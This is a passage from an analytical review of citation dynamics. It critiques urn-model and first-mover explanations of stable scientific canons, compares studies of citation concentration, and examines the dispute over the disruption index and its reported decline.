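2. With probability 0.8, a reference goes to an already-cited paper. The cited urn holds one copy of a paper for every citation it has received, so a paper with 20 citations is ten times as likely to get the reference as a paper with two.
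3. With probability 0.2, the reference goes to a paper from the uncited urn, where every paper has an equal chance.
4. At the end of the year, the newly cited papers move to the cited urn with all their citations, and the year's new papers enter the uncited urn.
5. Papers that have waited more than two years without a citation disappear from the model.

The number of new papers in year t is N₀e^(αt), where α is the growth parameter. When α = 0, the number is the same every year. Houssard and colleagues tried values of α up to 0.5, ran the simulation 100 times for each, and stopped each run at 50,000 papers. They took the 0.8 from real reference lists, and chose the two-year limit because about 90% of the papers they examined were first cited within two years.

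With faster growth, the Gini coefficient was higher, the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and discovery (how quickly the number of different cited papers rises with total citations) was slower. Houssard and colleagues conclude that exponential growth can produce a canon of aging papers even if authors never change how they choose references.

The highest growth rates in the model show how it behaves, but they are far above those in the 16 disciplines studied, where α ranged from 0.004 to 0.14. An α of 0.14 means growth of about 15% a year. At α = 0.5, yearly output grows by 65% a year and doubles in under 17 months.

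### One year by hand

Houssard and colleagues attribute the results to fast growth, which they say fills the uncited urn with so many papers that each gets too few citations to compete with established, highly cited papers when it moves to the cited urn. This explanation can be checked with average values.

The simulation starts with 100 uncited papers and 200 cited papers, which average two citations each, or 400 in all. The first batch has 150 papers, half the combined number. Their 1,500 references bring the total citations in the cited urn to 1,900. The first year is the same at every growth rate, and the runs diverge in the second. The table leaves out the few starting papers that are still uncited.

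| Year 2 | No growth (α = 0) | Fast growth (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| New papers | 150 | 247 |
| References they make | 1,500 | 2,470 |
| References to already-cited papers | 1,200 | 1,976 |
| References to the 150 uncited papers | 300 | 494 |
| Average citations per uncited paper | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Uncited papers that get their first citation | about 130 | about 144 |
| New citations for a paper that had 19 | 12 | about 20 |

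The average uncited paper gets more citations when the field grows faster, because this year's larger batch cites the papers in the uncited urn, which came out last year. Leaving aside papers that have already waited a year, the average is 10 × 0.2 × e^α, or 2e^α, which rises with α.

Newcomers also don't fall further behind relative to the established paper. That paper ends the year with 31 citations in the run without growth, about 15 times as many as the average newcomer, and with about 39 in the fast-growth run, about 12 times as many. Growth still helps uncited papers later on. When each literature has grown to nearly 5,000 papers, the established paper has about 260 to 270 citations in either run, while the average uncited paper gets 1.7 citations that year without growth and 3.2 with it.

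The explanation therefore doesn't follow from the stated rules. The simulation did produce the reported pattern, so something else must have caused it, probably something different for each of the three results.

**Discovery** is the clearest case. In the second year, 1,500 references bring about 130 papers their first citation, or 8.7 per 100 references. Under fast growth the figure is 5.8. It is lower because there is a shortage of uncited papers, the opposite of the proposed glut. Nearly all of last year's smaller batch has already been cited, so the remaining references go to the same papers again.

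The top 50 is probably more stable in a fast-growing field because more citations are made each year. Houssard and colleagues compare runs at the same total number of papers. When that total is nearly 5,000, the run without growth publishes 150 papers a year and the fast run about 1,800. That year, the established paper can expect about 7 citations in the run without growth and about 98 in the fast run. Random draws typically differ from these expected values by 2 or 3 citations (almost 40%) in the run without growth and by about 10 (10%) in the fast run. If luck changes the yearly counts proportionally less, the ranking will also change less, even though nobody's behavior has changed.

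**The Gini coefficient** is harder to explain. When the literature reaches nearly 5,000 papers, the newest batch makes up 3% of it without growth and 39% with fast growth. These papers have not yet had a chance to be cited, so including them raises the coefficient. If the coefficient among all other papers were 0.5, including the newest batch would raise it to about 0.52 without growth and 0.70 with fast growth. Houssard and colleagues describe the measure only as the Gini index of "the distribution of citations", which may leave out uncited papers. If it does, the source of the effect is unclear.

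### First movers

A stable canon can also arise in a model that includes neither overload nor a growth rate. In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, Newman (2008) worked out what preferential attachment implies for a field's earliest papers, using Price's model but letting an uncited paper's initial chance of being cited vary. The earliest papers get cited because there is nothing else to cite, and those citations then attract more.

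Newman derived a formula for the citations a paper should expect from its place in the sequence, t, which runs from 0 for the first paper to 1 for the latest. With the values that best fit 2,407 papers on the theory of networks, it is approximately

expected citations = 6.38 × (t^(−0.78) − 1)

A paper one-hundredth of the way through the sequence should have about 225 citations, a paper one-tenth of the way through about 32, and a paper in the middle fewer than 5. Actual citations declined similarly. The first 10% of papers averaged 101 citations, the next 10% averaged 26, and the latest 10% averaged 0.08. The papers spanned only ten years, so many in the second group were barely younger than those in the first.

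*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) uses an older model by the economist Herbert Simon to make a sharper prediction about a field's first paper. That paper should have several times as many citations as the pattern among later papers would imply. For Barabási and Albert's paper on preferential attachment and 692 later papers with "scale-free networks" in the title, the predicted factor was about 9.5 and the observed factor was 9.78. The agreement is close, but it comes from one case, and few fields begin so clearly with a single paper.

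Newman's other examples show that the first-mover effect depends on a field having a clear beginning. Papers on strange matter, a topic in particle physics, followed the predicted curve over 24 years, apart from a bump around 2000. Papers on adult neural stem cells showed no first-mover effect. The researchers belonged to a larger community that worked on neural stem cells in general, so the earliest of them never had the field to themselves. Most of the 241 subjects in Chu and Evans's data are even broader, and it would be hard to identify the first paper in oncology or surgery.

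The model also fails to explain why a fair number of late papers became highly cited, since it implies that this should almost never happen. A 2006 paper on the evolution of cooperation had only 63 citations by 2008, but this was 7.2 standard deviations above the average for papers published around the same time. By that measure it did slightly better than the most-cited paper in the data, a 1998 paper with 2,623 citations. Authors evidently notice some papers for their content, even when those papers appear late.

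### Size against growth rate

These models differ on whether the cause is a field's size, its growth rate, or neither. Overload depends on size, because a reader who faces 100,000 new papers a year is overwhelmed whether the number was half as large five years ago or the same. Interference also depends mainly on size, because it depends on how many papers arrive each year, not on how fast that number is growing. Houssard and colleagues blame the growth rate. In Newman's model, neither matters. Time is measured only by the order of publication, so the formula gives the same answer whether the papers appeared over two years or fifty.

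One field might publish 500 papers a year and grow by 40% a year, while another might have published 100,000 a year for decades without growing.

| Explanation | Small field, growing fast | Large field, not growing |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Canon stays open for now | Canon frozen |
| Interference | Open if ideas spread before many others arrive | Frozen if they do not |
| Growth rate, as Houssard and colleagues argue | Canon already settling | Canon more open |
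| First movers | Earliest papers lead if the field had a clean start | Earliest papers lead if the field had a clean start |

The small field would reach 100,000 papers a year after about 16 years. By then the overload explanation would also predict a stable canon there, so only the early years can distinguish the explanations. A stable canon in a small, fast-growing field would be evidence against overload, but not necessarily for growth, because a first-mover effect would produce the same pattern.

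The urn simulation can't separate the effect of a field's size from that of its growth rate. Houssard and colleagues compare runs when they have the same total number of papers, but the faster-growing run also has far more new papers that year. A better comparison would match the runs on yearly output and vary only the growth rate. If the top 50 is stable because the yearly counts are less noisy, most of the difference between the runs would then disappear, and the model would support size as the driver.

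Noise affects real citation data in the same way. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper can enter the top 50 with a few citations, so one or two more or fewer will change its rank. In a field with 100,000, the leading papers collect far more citations, so chance affects their ranks less. Some of the rise in year-to-year correlation that Chu and Evans found would therefore occur even if readers in large and small fields behaved identically. This would make the lists in large fields more stable, but it would not be a result of overload and would not hurt new ideas.

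A simulation can show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that those rules operate in science, and here several different sets of rules produce a stable canon. Houssard and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't measure the strength of growth's effect relative to other causes. For example, they fixed the probability of citing an already-cited paper at 0.8, although it has been rising slightly in their data, which suggests that authors' habits have also changed.

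Their model and Newman's also treat all papers as equally good. They show that an unequal, stable canon can arise without differences in quality, but we can't use them to tell whether a real canon deserves its place. If some papers are much better than others, and readers can tell, the best ones would also stay at the top for years. To distinguish that from a head start, we need to compare papers of similar quality that received different amounts of early attention.

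## Other citation data on concentration and turnover

Lists of the most-cited papers have also become more stable in other citation data. It is less clear whether citations have become more concentrated. Studies of the same database have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they treat uncited papers differently.

### Sixteen smaller fields

Houssard and colleagues built the urn model and also followed 16 sets of papers published from 1980 to 2019. Fourteen sets came from OpenAlex, a free database that tags papers with concepts such as cryptography or food security. The other two, neuroscience and sociology, came from lists of Web of Science journals. The OpenAlex concepts had roughly 100,000 papers each, so most of these fields averaged only a few thousand papers a year.

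In all 16 fields, the Gini coefficient of citation shares rose and the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year. Houssard and colleagues also tracked an "elite", the papers that together receive 80% of a year's citations. This elite shrank relative to the literature, and its average age rose by almost five years. In neuroscience, the elite grew younger until about 2000 and then began to age. Authors also increasingly cited elite papers together.

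The fraction of new papers with no citations after two years fell in every field, and the average number of early citations rose, even as the most-cited papers became harder to displace.

Since overload predicts an open canon in fields this small, their growing stability is mild evidence that something else is involved.

Part of the trend may come from the starting date. Houssard and colleagues considered only papers published since 1980, so the elite of 1985 could include papers at most five years old, while the elite of 2019 could include papers up to 39 years old. If the ages of cited papers always followed the same exponential curve with an average of ten years, excluding papers from before 1980 would make the average age appear to rise from 2.3 years in 1985 to 9.2 years in 2019, which is more than the reported increase.

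The cut-off, like the 1960 start of Chu and Evans's data, would also make the earliest top-50 lists look unstable. Later years are less affected, and Houssard and colleagues report a significant rise in stability since about 2000 when they rank papers by PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from well-cited papers.

They also found that the Gini coefficient rose more in fields that grew faster. This is their most direct evidence that growth matters, but growth is hard to separate from size in this sample. A field with 100,000 papers over 40 years would go from about 50 papers a year to about 14,000 at the highest growth rate they observed, and from about 2,300 to 2,700 at the lowest. The fast-growing field would end up publishing about five times as many papers a year. The comparison also uses 1980 as its baseline, when the cut-off would have left only papers from that year to cite.

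### Opposite answers about concentration

The dispute over concentration goes back at least to 2008, when James Evans, later Chu's co-author, reported that as journals went online, researchers began to cite newer papers and to concentrate their citations on fewer of them. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, replied with Web of Science data on more than 27 million papers. Among medical papers published in 1990, 24% accounted for 80% of the citations the group received within two years. For those published in 2005, the share was 33%. In the natural sciences and engineering, the share rose from 23% to 28%.

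Larivière and colleagues called their evidence of declining concentration "practically irrefutable", but in medicine and in the natural sciences and engineering, concentration rose from the 1960s until about 1990 before it fell. They acknowledged that they had no data on which journals were online, so Evans could have been right about the effect of online access even if other changes outweighed it.

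One of their measures, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is weak evidence for either side because it tends to fall as the literature grows, even when nothing else changes. The index, which Evans had also used, is the sum of the squares of all the papers' citation shares. If 100 papers share citations equally, it is 0.01, and if 200 do, it is 0.005.

Larivière and colleagues found that a growing fraction of papers accounted for 80% of citations, while Houssard and colleagues found that a shrinking fraction did. Both can be right, because Larivière and colleagues compared papers published in the same year, while Houssard and colleagues counted all the citations made in a year, whatever the age of the cited paper. If each new year's papers share their citations more evenly than the previous year's, but authors devote a growing part of their reference lists to a few classics, concentration falls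 among papers of the same age and rises across the literature as a whole. Chu and Evans's claim is about competition between old and new papers, so the decline in concentration that Larivière and colleagues found doesn't refute it.

Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, measured concentration in Web of Science data by the citations that papers later received and by the references made in a given year, each with and without uncited papers. Their main analysis used only journals that the database had covered since 1980, so that new journals would not affect the result. With uncited papers included, the Gini coefficient fell by 5 to 8% on both measures. Without them, it fell by up to 2.5% for citations received but rose by 4 to 7% for references made.

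Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, also found that uncited papers accounted for most of the decline in inequality. In 1980, about 30% of science papers were uncited five years after publication, compared with about 10% in 2005. The Gini coefficient also fell when they looked only at *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, so the decline wasn't simply caused by the database adding weaker journals.

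Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, argue that even this decline is mostly an illusion. They simulated a literature in which the top 1% of papers were always 64 times as likely to get a citation as those in the bottom 70%. The Gini coefficient still fell when only the numbers of papers and citations grew, as they had in reality. After they corrected the real data for this bias, inequality was largely stable.

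| Study | Years | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larivière and colleagues | 1900–2007 | Fraction of a year's papers that receives 80% of their citations within two years | Less concentrated overall, but more so from the 1960s to about 1990 |
| Pan and colleagues | 1965–2012 | Gini coefficient of citations within five years | Fell, mainly because fewer papers were uncited |
| Kim and colleagues | 1996–2014 | Gini coefficient of citations within two years, corrected for growth | Largely stable |
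| Kozlowski and colleagues | 1980–2020 | Gini coefficient of references made each year to recent papers | Rose without uncited papers, fell with them |
| Houssard and colleagues | 1980–2019 | Gini coefficient of citation shares each year | Rose |

The first four studies used the Web of Science, so differences between databases cannot explain the disagreement among them. The fifth used OpenAlex, which includes many minor papers that the Web of Science leaves out, and this may have affected its results.

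Kozlowski and colleagues counted only references to work at most ten years old. A classic from 1976 could not affect their figures for 2010, so we can't use their measure to tell whether an old canon was taking a growing share of citations.

Citation inequality can also rise between authors or countries while it falls between papers. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, a 2021 study by Mathias Nielsen and Jens Peter Andersen found that the most-cited authors were receiving a growing share of all citations, even after allowing for growth in papers and reference lists. A few authors could increase their share just by writing more papers. In *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries*, Gomez, Herman and Parigi (2022) found growing inequality between countries that do similar research. Neither result implies that the canon of papers is becoming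 more dominant.

### How uncited papers change the answer

If every paper in a field had the same chance of being cited, and the average number of citations per paper rose from 0.5 to 2, luck alone would produce the following figures.

| Average citations per paper | Papers uncited | Gini coefficient, all papers | Gini coefficient, cited papers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
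| 2 | 14% | 0.39 | 0.29 |

If we include uncited papers, inequality seems to fall sharply over time because many papers move up from zero. If we leave them out, it seems to rise sharply, because almost every paper enters the list with a single citation and the list looks nearly equal until some papers collect more.

Kozlowski and colleagues prefer to include uncited papers because journals accepted them as contributions to science. This seems right for measuring how evenly citations are spread among papers published in the same year. It is less clearly right for studying the canon, because counting a growing archive of forgotten papers would make attention look more unequal even if researchers divided it among current work exactly as before.

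Chu and Evans seem to have left out papers with no citations that year. In Electrical and Electronic Engineering, at 10,000 papers a year, the bottom half of the list received 43.7% of citations, which would hardly be possible if uncited papers were included. If each paper in the bottom half had one citation, the average for the whole list was 0.5 / 0.437, or about 1.14 citations per paper.

At 50,000 papers a year, the bottom half's share of just over 20% implies an average of about 2.4 citations per paper. Even if all papers were equally likely to be cited, the rise to this average would have cut the bottom half's share to about 30%. So more than half of the 23-point fall could have happened without any change in how authors chose their references.

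This also helps explain why the bottom half lost so much more than the top 1% gained over that period. It is a weaker explanation of what happened between 50,000 and 100,000 papers, when the top 1% kept gaining but the bottom half's share hardly changed.

### Older papers and forgotten ones

A canon could also stay in place because researchers are reading further back. Pan and colleagues examined 837 million references and found that the share going to papers between about 6 and 50 years old rose by 25% on average, while the shares going to very recent and very old papers fell. In the social sciences, the upper limit was nearer 20 years. Their data don't have the 1980 cut-off, so at least some of the aging that Houssard and colleagues report is probably real.

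This conflicts with Evans's finding that online access led researchers to newer work. Pan and colleagues tested his explanation in a citation model by raising the share of references that authors found through other papers' reference lists from one in five to two in five. Citations to very recent and very old papers fell, and inequality rose. They conclude that any effect of hyperlinks on the age of citations was probably small compared with the effect of growth. Longer reference lists had a similar effect on citation age in the model but lowered inequality, so the two changes could partly offset each other's effects on inequality.

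Pietro Parolo and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2015 that attention to papers was decaying faster. Pan and colleagues cite a study of such decay to show that adjusting for growth in the number of papers can drastically change a measured trend. New papers compete with older ones for attention, and as more appear each year, a paper may be forgotten in fewer years even though no fewer papers have appeared since. Houssard and colleagues found slower decay after a paper's peak, but they considered only papers with at least ten citations.

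Reisz, Servedio and colleagues (2022), in *Loss of sustainability in scientific work*, allowed for growth in a study of about 600,000 papers in American Physical Society journals. In their model, a paper's chance of being cited is proportional to

(k + 1) × (t + 1)^(−1.42)

where k is the number of citations it already has and t is its age in years. At age ten, a paper is only about a thirtieth as likely to get the next citation as a brand-new paper with the same number of citations. To make up for this, it would need about 30 times as large a value of k + 1.

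The most famous papers didn't follow this curve, and Reisz and colleagues gave each of them its own rate of forgetting. In years when one of the 30 most-cited papers appeared, such papers made up 0.03% of publications but received an average of 14% of all later citations to that year's work. This is broadly consistent with Chu and Evans's finding that the top papers in large fields keep their citations while others fade. It also shows how the top 50 can stay the same while the papers below them change rapidly. If the model holds, 95% of the papers that physicists cite in 2050 have yet to be published.

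### How much stability chance would produce

Chu and Evans acknowledge that natural fluctuations can change citation rankings. Such fluctuations matter less in large fields, where the leading papers have more citations.

Suppose each paper's yearly citations vary randomly around a fixed average, following a Poisson distribution, so the standard deviation is the square root of the average. If two papers average 20 and 24 citations, the gap between them averages 4 with a standard deviation of √44, or 6.6, and the paper with the lower average comes out ahead in about 27% of years. If they average 200 and 240, also a 20% difference, the gap averages 40 with a standard deviation of 21, and the paper with the lower average comes out ahead in only about 3% of years. The two papers would switch order from one year to the next about 40% of the time at the lower counts and 5% at the higher ones.

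These counts are roughly consistent with Chu and Evans's data. If the estimates above for electrical engineering are correct, papers in the top 0.1% averaged about 17 citations a year from within the subject when the subject had 10,000 new papers a year, and about 140 when it had 100,000.

The same assumptions give a rough prediction for a whole list. If V is the variance of the papers' long-run averages and M is their mean, the expected correlation between two years is

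correlation = V / (V + M)

because chance adds a variance of M to each year's counts. If every paper's average doubles, V is multiplied by four and M by two, so V / M doubles. A correlation of 0.25 requires V / M to be 0.33, and 0.74 requires it to be 2.85. Papers at the top would therefore need about 8.5 times as many citations to produce the entire difference that Chu and Evans report between fields with 1,000 and 100,000 papers a year. In electrical engineering, the top papers' citations rose about eightfold when the field grew only tenfold.

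This calculation uses a fixed list and actual counts, whereas Chu and Evans selected the top 50 by one year's citations and correlated ranks. Real citations also fluctuate more than a Poisson distribution implies, because topics go in and out of fashion and authors copy one another's references. If fashion changes a paper's citations by 20%, it does so whether the paper has 20 citations or 200, so higher counts do not remove this variation. Still, chance could easily account for the much smaller effect of 0.09 per tenfold growth that Chu and Evans found after allowing for subject and year. Their controls do not remove the effect of chance, because a subject's top papers collect more citations as the subject grows.

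Chance could also explain part of two other findings:

- **Decay at the top.** A paper that averages 20 citations and gets 25 in a lucky year will typically lose 20% the next year. A paper that averages 200 and is equally lucky will get about 216 and lose only 7%. The top papers in large fields would therefore seem to hold on to their citations better even if no paper's underlying popularity had changed.
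- **Entry into the canon.** Because a single year in the top 0.1% counts as entry, lucky years bring more papers into the canon in small fields. A lower rate of entry in large fields need not mean that good papers are being overlooked.

Chance cannot explain why the top papers' share of citations rose. When counts are low, the papers at the top in any year are there partly by luck, which exaggerates their share. The higher counts in large fields remove some of this exaggeration, so chance alone would make those fields look less concentrated. Leaving out uncited papers could still have raised the top share artificially, because as more old papers get at least one citation, the list grows longer and its top 0.1% contains more papers.

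Chance also doesn't explain why the same engineers were more likely to cite top papers when their field was larger, although this result has the problems with calendar time described earlier. Chance has no obvious bearing on the fall in disruption either, since random changes in a paper's citation count don't determine whether the papers that cite it also cite its sources.

### Tests of field size

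A convincing test would compare fields of different sizes in the same year, or follow fields whose size changed at different times, and would also correct for the number of citations. *Research Explosion* (He, Sun and Lu, 2023) comes close to such a test in scale, with 60.8 million papers published from 1960 to 2015. It uses the total number of papers published so far to predict how many citations a new paper would get in its first five years, controlling for the number, age and popularity of its references. A larger total was associated with fewer citations in 15 of 20 fields. The five exceptions include engineering and biology, the broad areas that contain two of Chu and Evans's main examples.

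But He and colleagues used the total for all of science, which is the same for every paper published in a given year, so their result can't distinguish the effect of growth from that of anything else that changed over time. It also doesn't show whether the size of individual fields matters. And it concerns ordinary papers, which could get fewer citations without the canon becoming more stable.

More recent studies touch on field size without isolating its effect on the canon. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) reports that papers that open new gaps for later research to fill make up 0.47% of publications in medicine and 5.78% in art. Much of this difference comes from dividing by the number of papers, and gaps also close at different speeds in different fields, so the percentages are not clear evidence that large fields open fewer gaps.

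*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the average time for highly cited computer vision papers to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400. This fits Chu and Evans's prediction that successful papers in large fields rise quickly, but reaching 100 citations is also easier when a field makes more citations overall.

*A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics and* (2026) simulated the field and found that a flood of machine-generated papers lowered the field's entropy, a measure of the diversity of its concepts, by 0.47 within five years. A critic of rapid growth would expect a decline, but the result concerns a simulated field's topics, not which papers real researchers cite.

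Researchers could test the role of chance with existing records. They could discard a large field's citations at random until its top papers had only as many as those in a small field, then rank the papers again for each year. If the thinned lists changed as much from year to year as the small field's lists, higher citation counts would be enough to explain the large field's greater stability. If they remained much steadier, overload or some other effect of size would be a better explanation.

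## Whether papers have become less disruptive and novel ones are neglected

Two of Chu and Evans's six predictions are about disruption and depend on the disruption index, D. Since 2023, researchers have argued over whether the best-known finding made with that index is real.

### The reported decline

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated D for 24.7 million Web of Science papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They counted citations from the first five years after publication. Average D fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Most of the fall came in the early decades. They found similar declines in four other databases, in papers from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, and in Nobel-winning papers.

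The starting values look too high. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, a standard example of a disruptive paper, has a D of 0.62. If D measures disruption as intended, the average social science paper of 1945 was almost as disruptive.

Park and colleagues also looked for signs of decline in the wording of titles. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance", which is suggestive. The ratio of different words to total words also fell, by 76.5% in the social sciences and 88% in technology, but this ratio falls automatically as a body of text grows, because common words recur. If 100 titles contain 600 different words, 10,000 titles won't contain 60,000. The ratio is therefore evidence of decline only if the samples from each year are the same size.

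The average fell, but the number of highly disruptive papers (D above 0.25) hardly changed from year to year. Park and colleagues suggest that science may have a fixed "carrying capacity" for such work, although the fields that produced it kept changing. If their count includes papers that the database lists without references, missing data may partly explain the steady number, for reasons given below.

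Chu and Evans's percentages look less bleak when converted to counts, because larger fields still produce more disruptive papers. By their much looser threshold for high disruption, a D of at least 0.0256, a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year produces about 88 highly disruptive ones, a field that publishes 10,000 produces about 360, and a field that publishes 100,000 produces about 600. A hundredfold increase in output thus brings only about a sevenfold increase in highly disruptive papers.

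Park and colleagues also tested whether D falls as the stock of papers in a field grows. It fell for patents but rose for papers. They cite Chu and Evans as earlier work consistent with this, which is puzzling, because Chu and Evans reported that papers in larger fields are less disruptive. The tests differ in that Park and colleagues used a field's stock, which includes all its past papers, while Chu and Evans used one year's output. But stock and yearly output usually rise together, so the positive result for papers counts against Chu and Evans's fifth prediction.

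### Papers listed without references

If a paper has no references, n_j and n_k are both zero, because no later paper can cite its sources. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum D of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such papers produced the reported decline.

Holst and colleagues noticed that Park and colleagues' chart of the distribution of D left out 972,161 papers with a D of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the chart, but the yearly averages still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline in average D almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank but remained.

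The Web of Science data that Park and colleagues had released did not include the number of references, so Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, a free database. There, 97% of papers with a D of 1 had no listed references. They checked 100 of these papers by hand and found that 93 did have references in the original document. They argue that the databases had missed the references of many older papers, and that the apparent decline in disruption came from better record-keeping.

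These papers make up 4.3% of the Web of Science sample, so they contribute about 0.043 to its average D. The average paper has a D of 0.040 in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), a reply to Holst and colleagues. If both figures describe the same sample, the other 95.7% of papers average slightly below zero.

The reply criticizes the SciSciNet data. About 20% of the records that Park and colleagues could match to another database were not research papers, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the Captain Underpants children's books. Of the 100 papers checked by hand, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. This answers the hand check well, but it does not explain why the decline almost vanished in the Web of Science data too. A better objection to that result is that Holst and colleagues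 removed papers because of their high scores, which is a poor way to test whether scores have fallen.

Park and colleagues also defend keeping papers without references, since some important ones really have none. Their examples include the 1935 paper on quantum entanglement by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen and Dennis Gabor's paper on holography. But D cannot distinguish these papers from a forgettable note that one person cited, so excluding them would remove a few breakthroughs from the data but no information about how disruptive they were.

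The most informative part of the reply is a regression that separates papers without references from the rest and controls for other changes in citation practice. D still falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues point out that this fall is almost as large as the difference between an average paper and an average Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131. However, D originally fell by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences, so less than a quarter of either fall remains. The other controls, and not only the papers without references, may explain part of the difference.

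By the same estimate, a rise of 0.082 would take a paper from the median to the 93rd percentile. The decline sounds large in these terms because most papers' D scores cluster closely around zero, so any bias that shifts D by a few hundredths can also greatly change a paper's rank.

The two groups also disagree about a test that randomizes citations. Park and colleagues had shuffled the citations between papers, keeping the number that each paper made and received, and found that real papers were increasingly less disruptive than papers in the shuffled network. Holst and colleagues replied that average D fell in the shuffled network too, even though its citations were random. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling preserves n_k, and repeated the test with a version of D that leaves n_k out. This version fell in the real network but stayed flat in the shuffled one.

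The flat line is weaker evidence than it seems, because after shuffling, hardly any paper cites both a work and that work's sources, so the score without n_k is close to its maximum of 1 every year. The comparison confirms that authors increasingly cite papers together with their sources, but it doesn't show why.

### Longer reference lists

One possible reason is that authors now cite more of everything. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, rewrite the index as

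D = [(n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j)] / (1 + R_k), where R_k = n_k / (n_i + n_j)

The part in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, but R_k has no upper limit. A paper with more references usually has a larger R_k, because each reference brings in other papers that cite it. A larger R_k moves D towards zero even if the paper is just as original.

A hypothetical paper has ten references and the same counts as paper U in the first section. Thirteen later papers cite it without citing its references, seven cite it and at least one of its references, and 130 cite a reference but not the paper. If the author had added ten more references, and another 130 papers had cited one of those but not the paper, its text and its 20 citing papers would be the same.

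| Version of the paper | n_i | n_j | n_k | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten references | 13 | 7 | 130 | 0.040 |
| Twenty references | 13 | 7 | 260 | 0.021 |
| Twenty, and three of the 13 also cite an added reference | 10 | 10 | 260 | 0 |
| Twenty, and five of the 13 also cite an added reference | 8 | 12 | 260 | −0.014 |

Doubling the reference list nearly halves D. Someone who cites the paper is also more likely to happen to cite one of its sources, which can make D negative. The paper in the last row would count as developing earlier work, although its contents are the same as in the first row.

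Reference lists have grown by more than this. In the data that Petersen and colleagues used, the average rose from 9 references in the 1960s to 23 in the 2000s. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average in *Nature* rose from 7 in 1970 to 51 in 2020.

Park and colleagues had tried to correct for this by subtracting a paper's number of references from n_k. In the example, the correction gives 0.043 (6/140) for the version with ten references and 0.023 (6/260) for the one with twenty. Almost all of the bias remains, as Petersen and colleagues argue in general terms.

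They support the argument with several kinds of evidence, including simulated literatures in which the distribution of D stayed stable when reference lists did not grow. They also compared ordinary *PNAS* articles with *PNAS Plus* articles, a longer format with more references, and report that the results fit their explanation. The comparison is useful because the journal and the years are the same, although authors who write longer papers may also be doing a different kind of work.

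It is less certain how much of the decline this explains. Petersen and colleagues estimated from papers published between 1990 and 2009 that D falls by about 0.06 as the number of references rises from 5 to 50. At that rate, the rise from 9 to 23 references would lower D by only about 0.02. But the estimate compares papers from the same year, so it leaves out the effect of longer reference lists in other papers. Park and colleagues' regression controls for a paper's own number of references, but the decline of 0.082 that remains may still include some of the effect of longer lists in the papers that cite it.

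### What remains of the decline and of Chu and Evans's results

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory by a group that includes Park, Leahey and Funk, lists nearly 100 studies that report a decline. It includes the critique by Holst and colleagues because their regression also found a statistically significant decline. But with tens of millions of papers, even a trivial decline would be statistically significant. Many of the other studies use versions of the same index, so they may share its biases.

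Some of the evidence avoids part of the problem. Park and colleagues cite an analysis of 114 million papers by Yu and colleagues, who tried to account for both missing references and citation inflation and still found a decline. Kedrick and colleagues studied 2.6 million papers in physics and the social sciences and found that turnover among the core concepts fell by about 16% between 1965 and 2016. Petersen and colleagues, however, examined 7.8 million papers and found that D rose slightly from 2005 to 2015. They conclude that the changes over time are too small to matter for policy. D has probably declined modestly over the long term, but the near-total collapse shown in the 2023 charts seems unlikely.

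*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* raises a doubt that better data would not settle, which is whether D measures originality at all. A paper can get a D of 0.33 from just three later papers, if two cite it but none of its references and the third cites both it and one of its references. The article also mentions a 2026 study that found no correlation between disruption scores and researchers' assessments of their own work.

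These problems weaken Chu and Evans's sixth result, the fall in the share of highly disruptive papers, more than their fifth. The paper in the example passes their threshold with ten references and fails with twenty, even if nothing else changes. Most of their large fields are from recent decades, when reference lists were longer, and they don't adjust this result for the year.

The fifth result, the fall in the share of papers with a positive D, is more reliable because the sign of D doesn't depend on n_k. But longer reference lists can still change the sign, as the last row of the table shows. If the scores included papers recorded without references, every one of those with a citation would also count as disruptive, and these records are more common in early years, when fields were small.

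In Petersen and colleagues' argument, growth in the number of papers does not automatically lower D. More papers bring more citations both to a paper and to its references, so the number of papers roughly cancels out and only the length of reference lists matters. An effect of field size on D could therefore be real. Petersen and colleagues note that the life and physical sciences, which publish more, have lower scores than the social sciences in the same year. They take this as a sign of bias, but Chu and Evans would predict it too. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to compare large and small fields in the same year, using papers with reference lists of similar length.

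### Whether disruptive papers get less attention

Even if D is a poor measure of progress, Chu and Evans could still be right that large fields neglect original work. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing the D of 482,566 papers from American Physical Society journals with the citations each received in its first five years. More disruptive papers tended to get more citations before 1960 but fewer after 2000.

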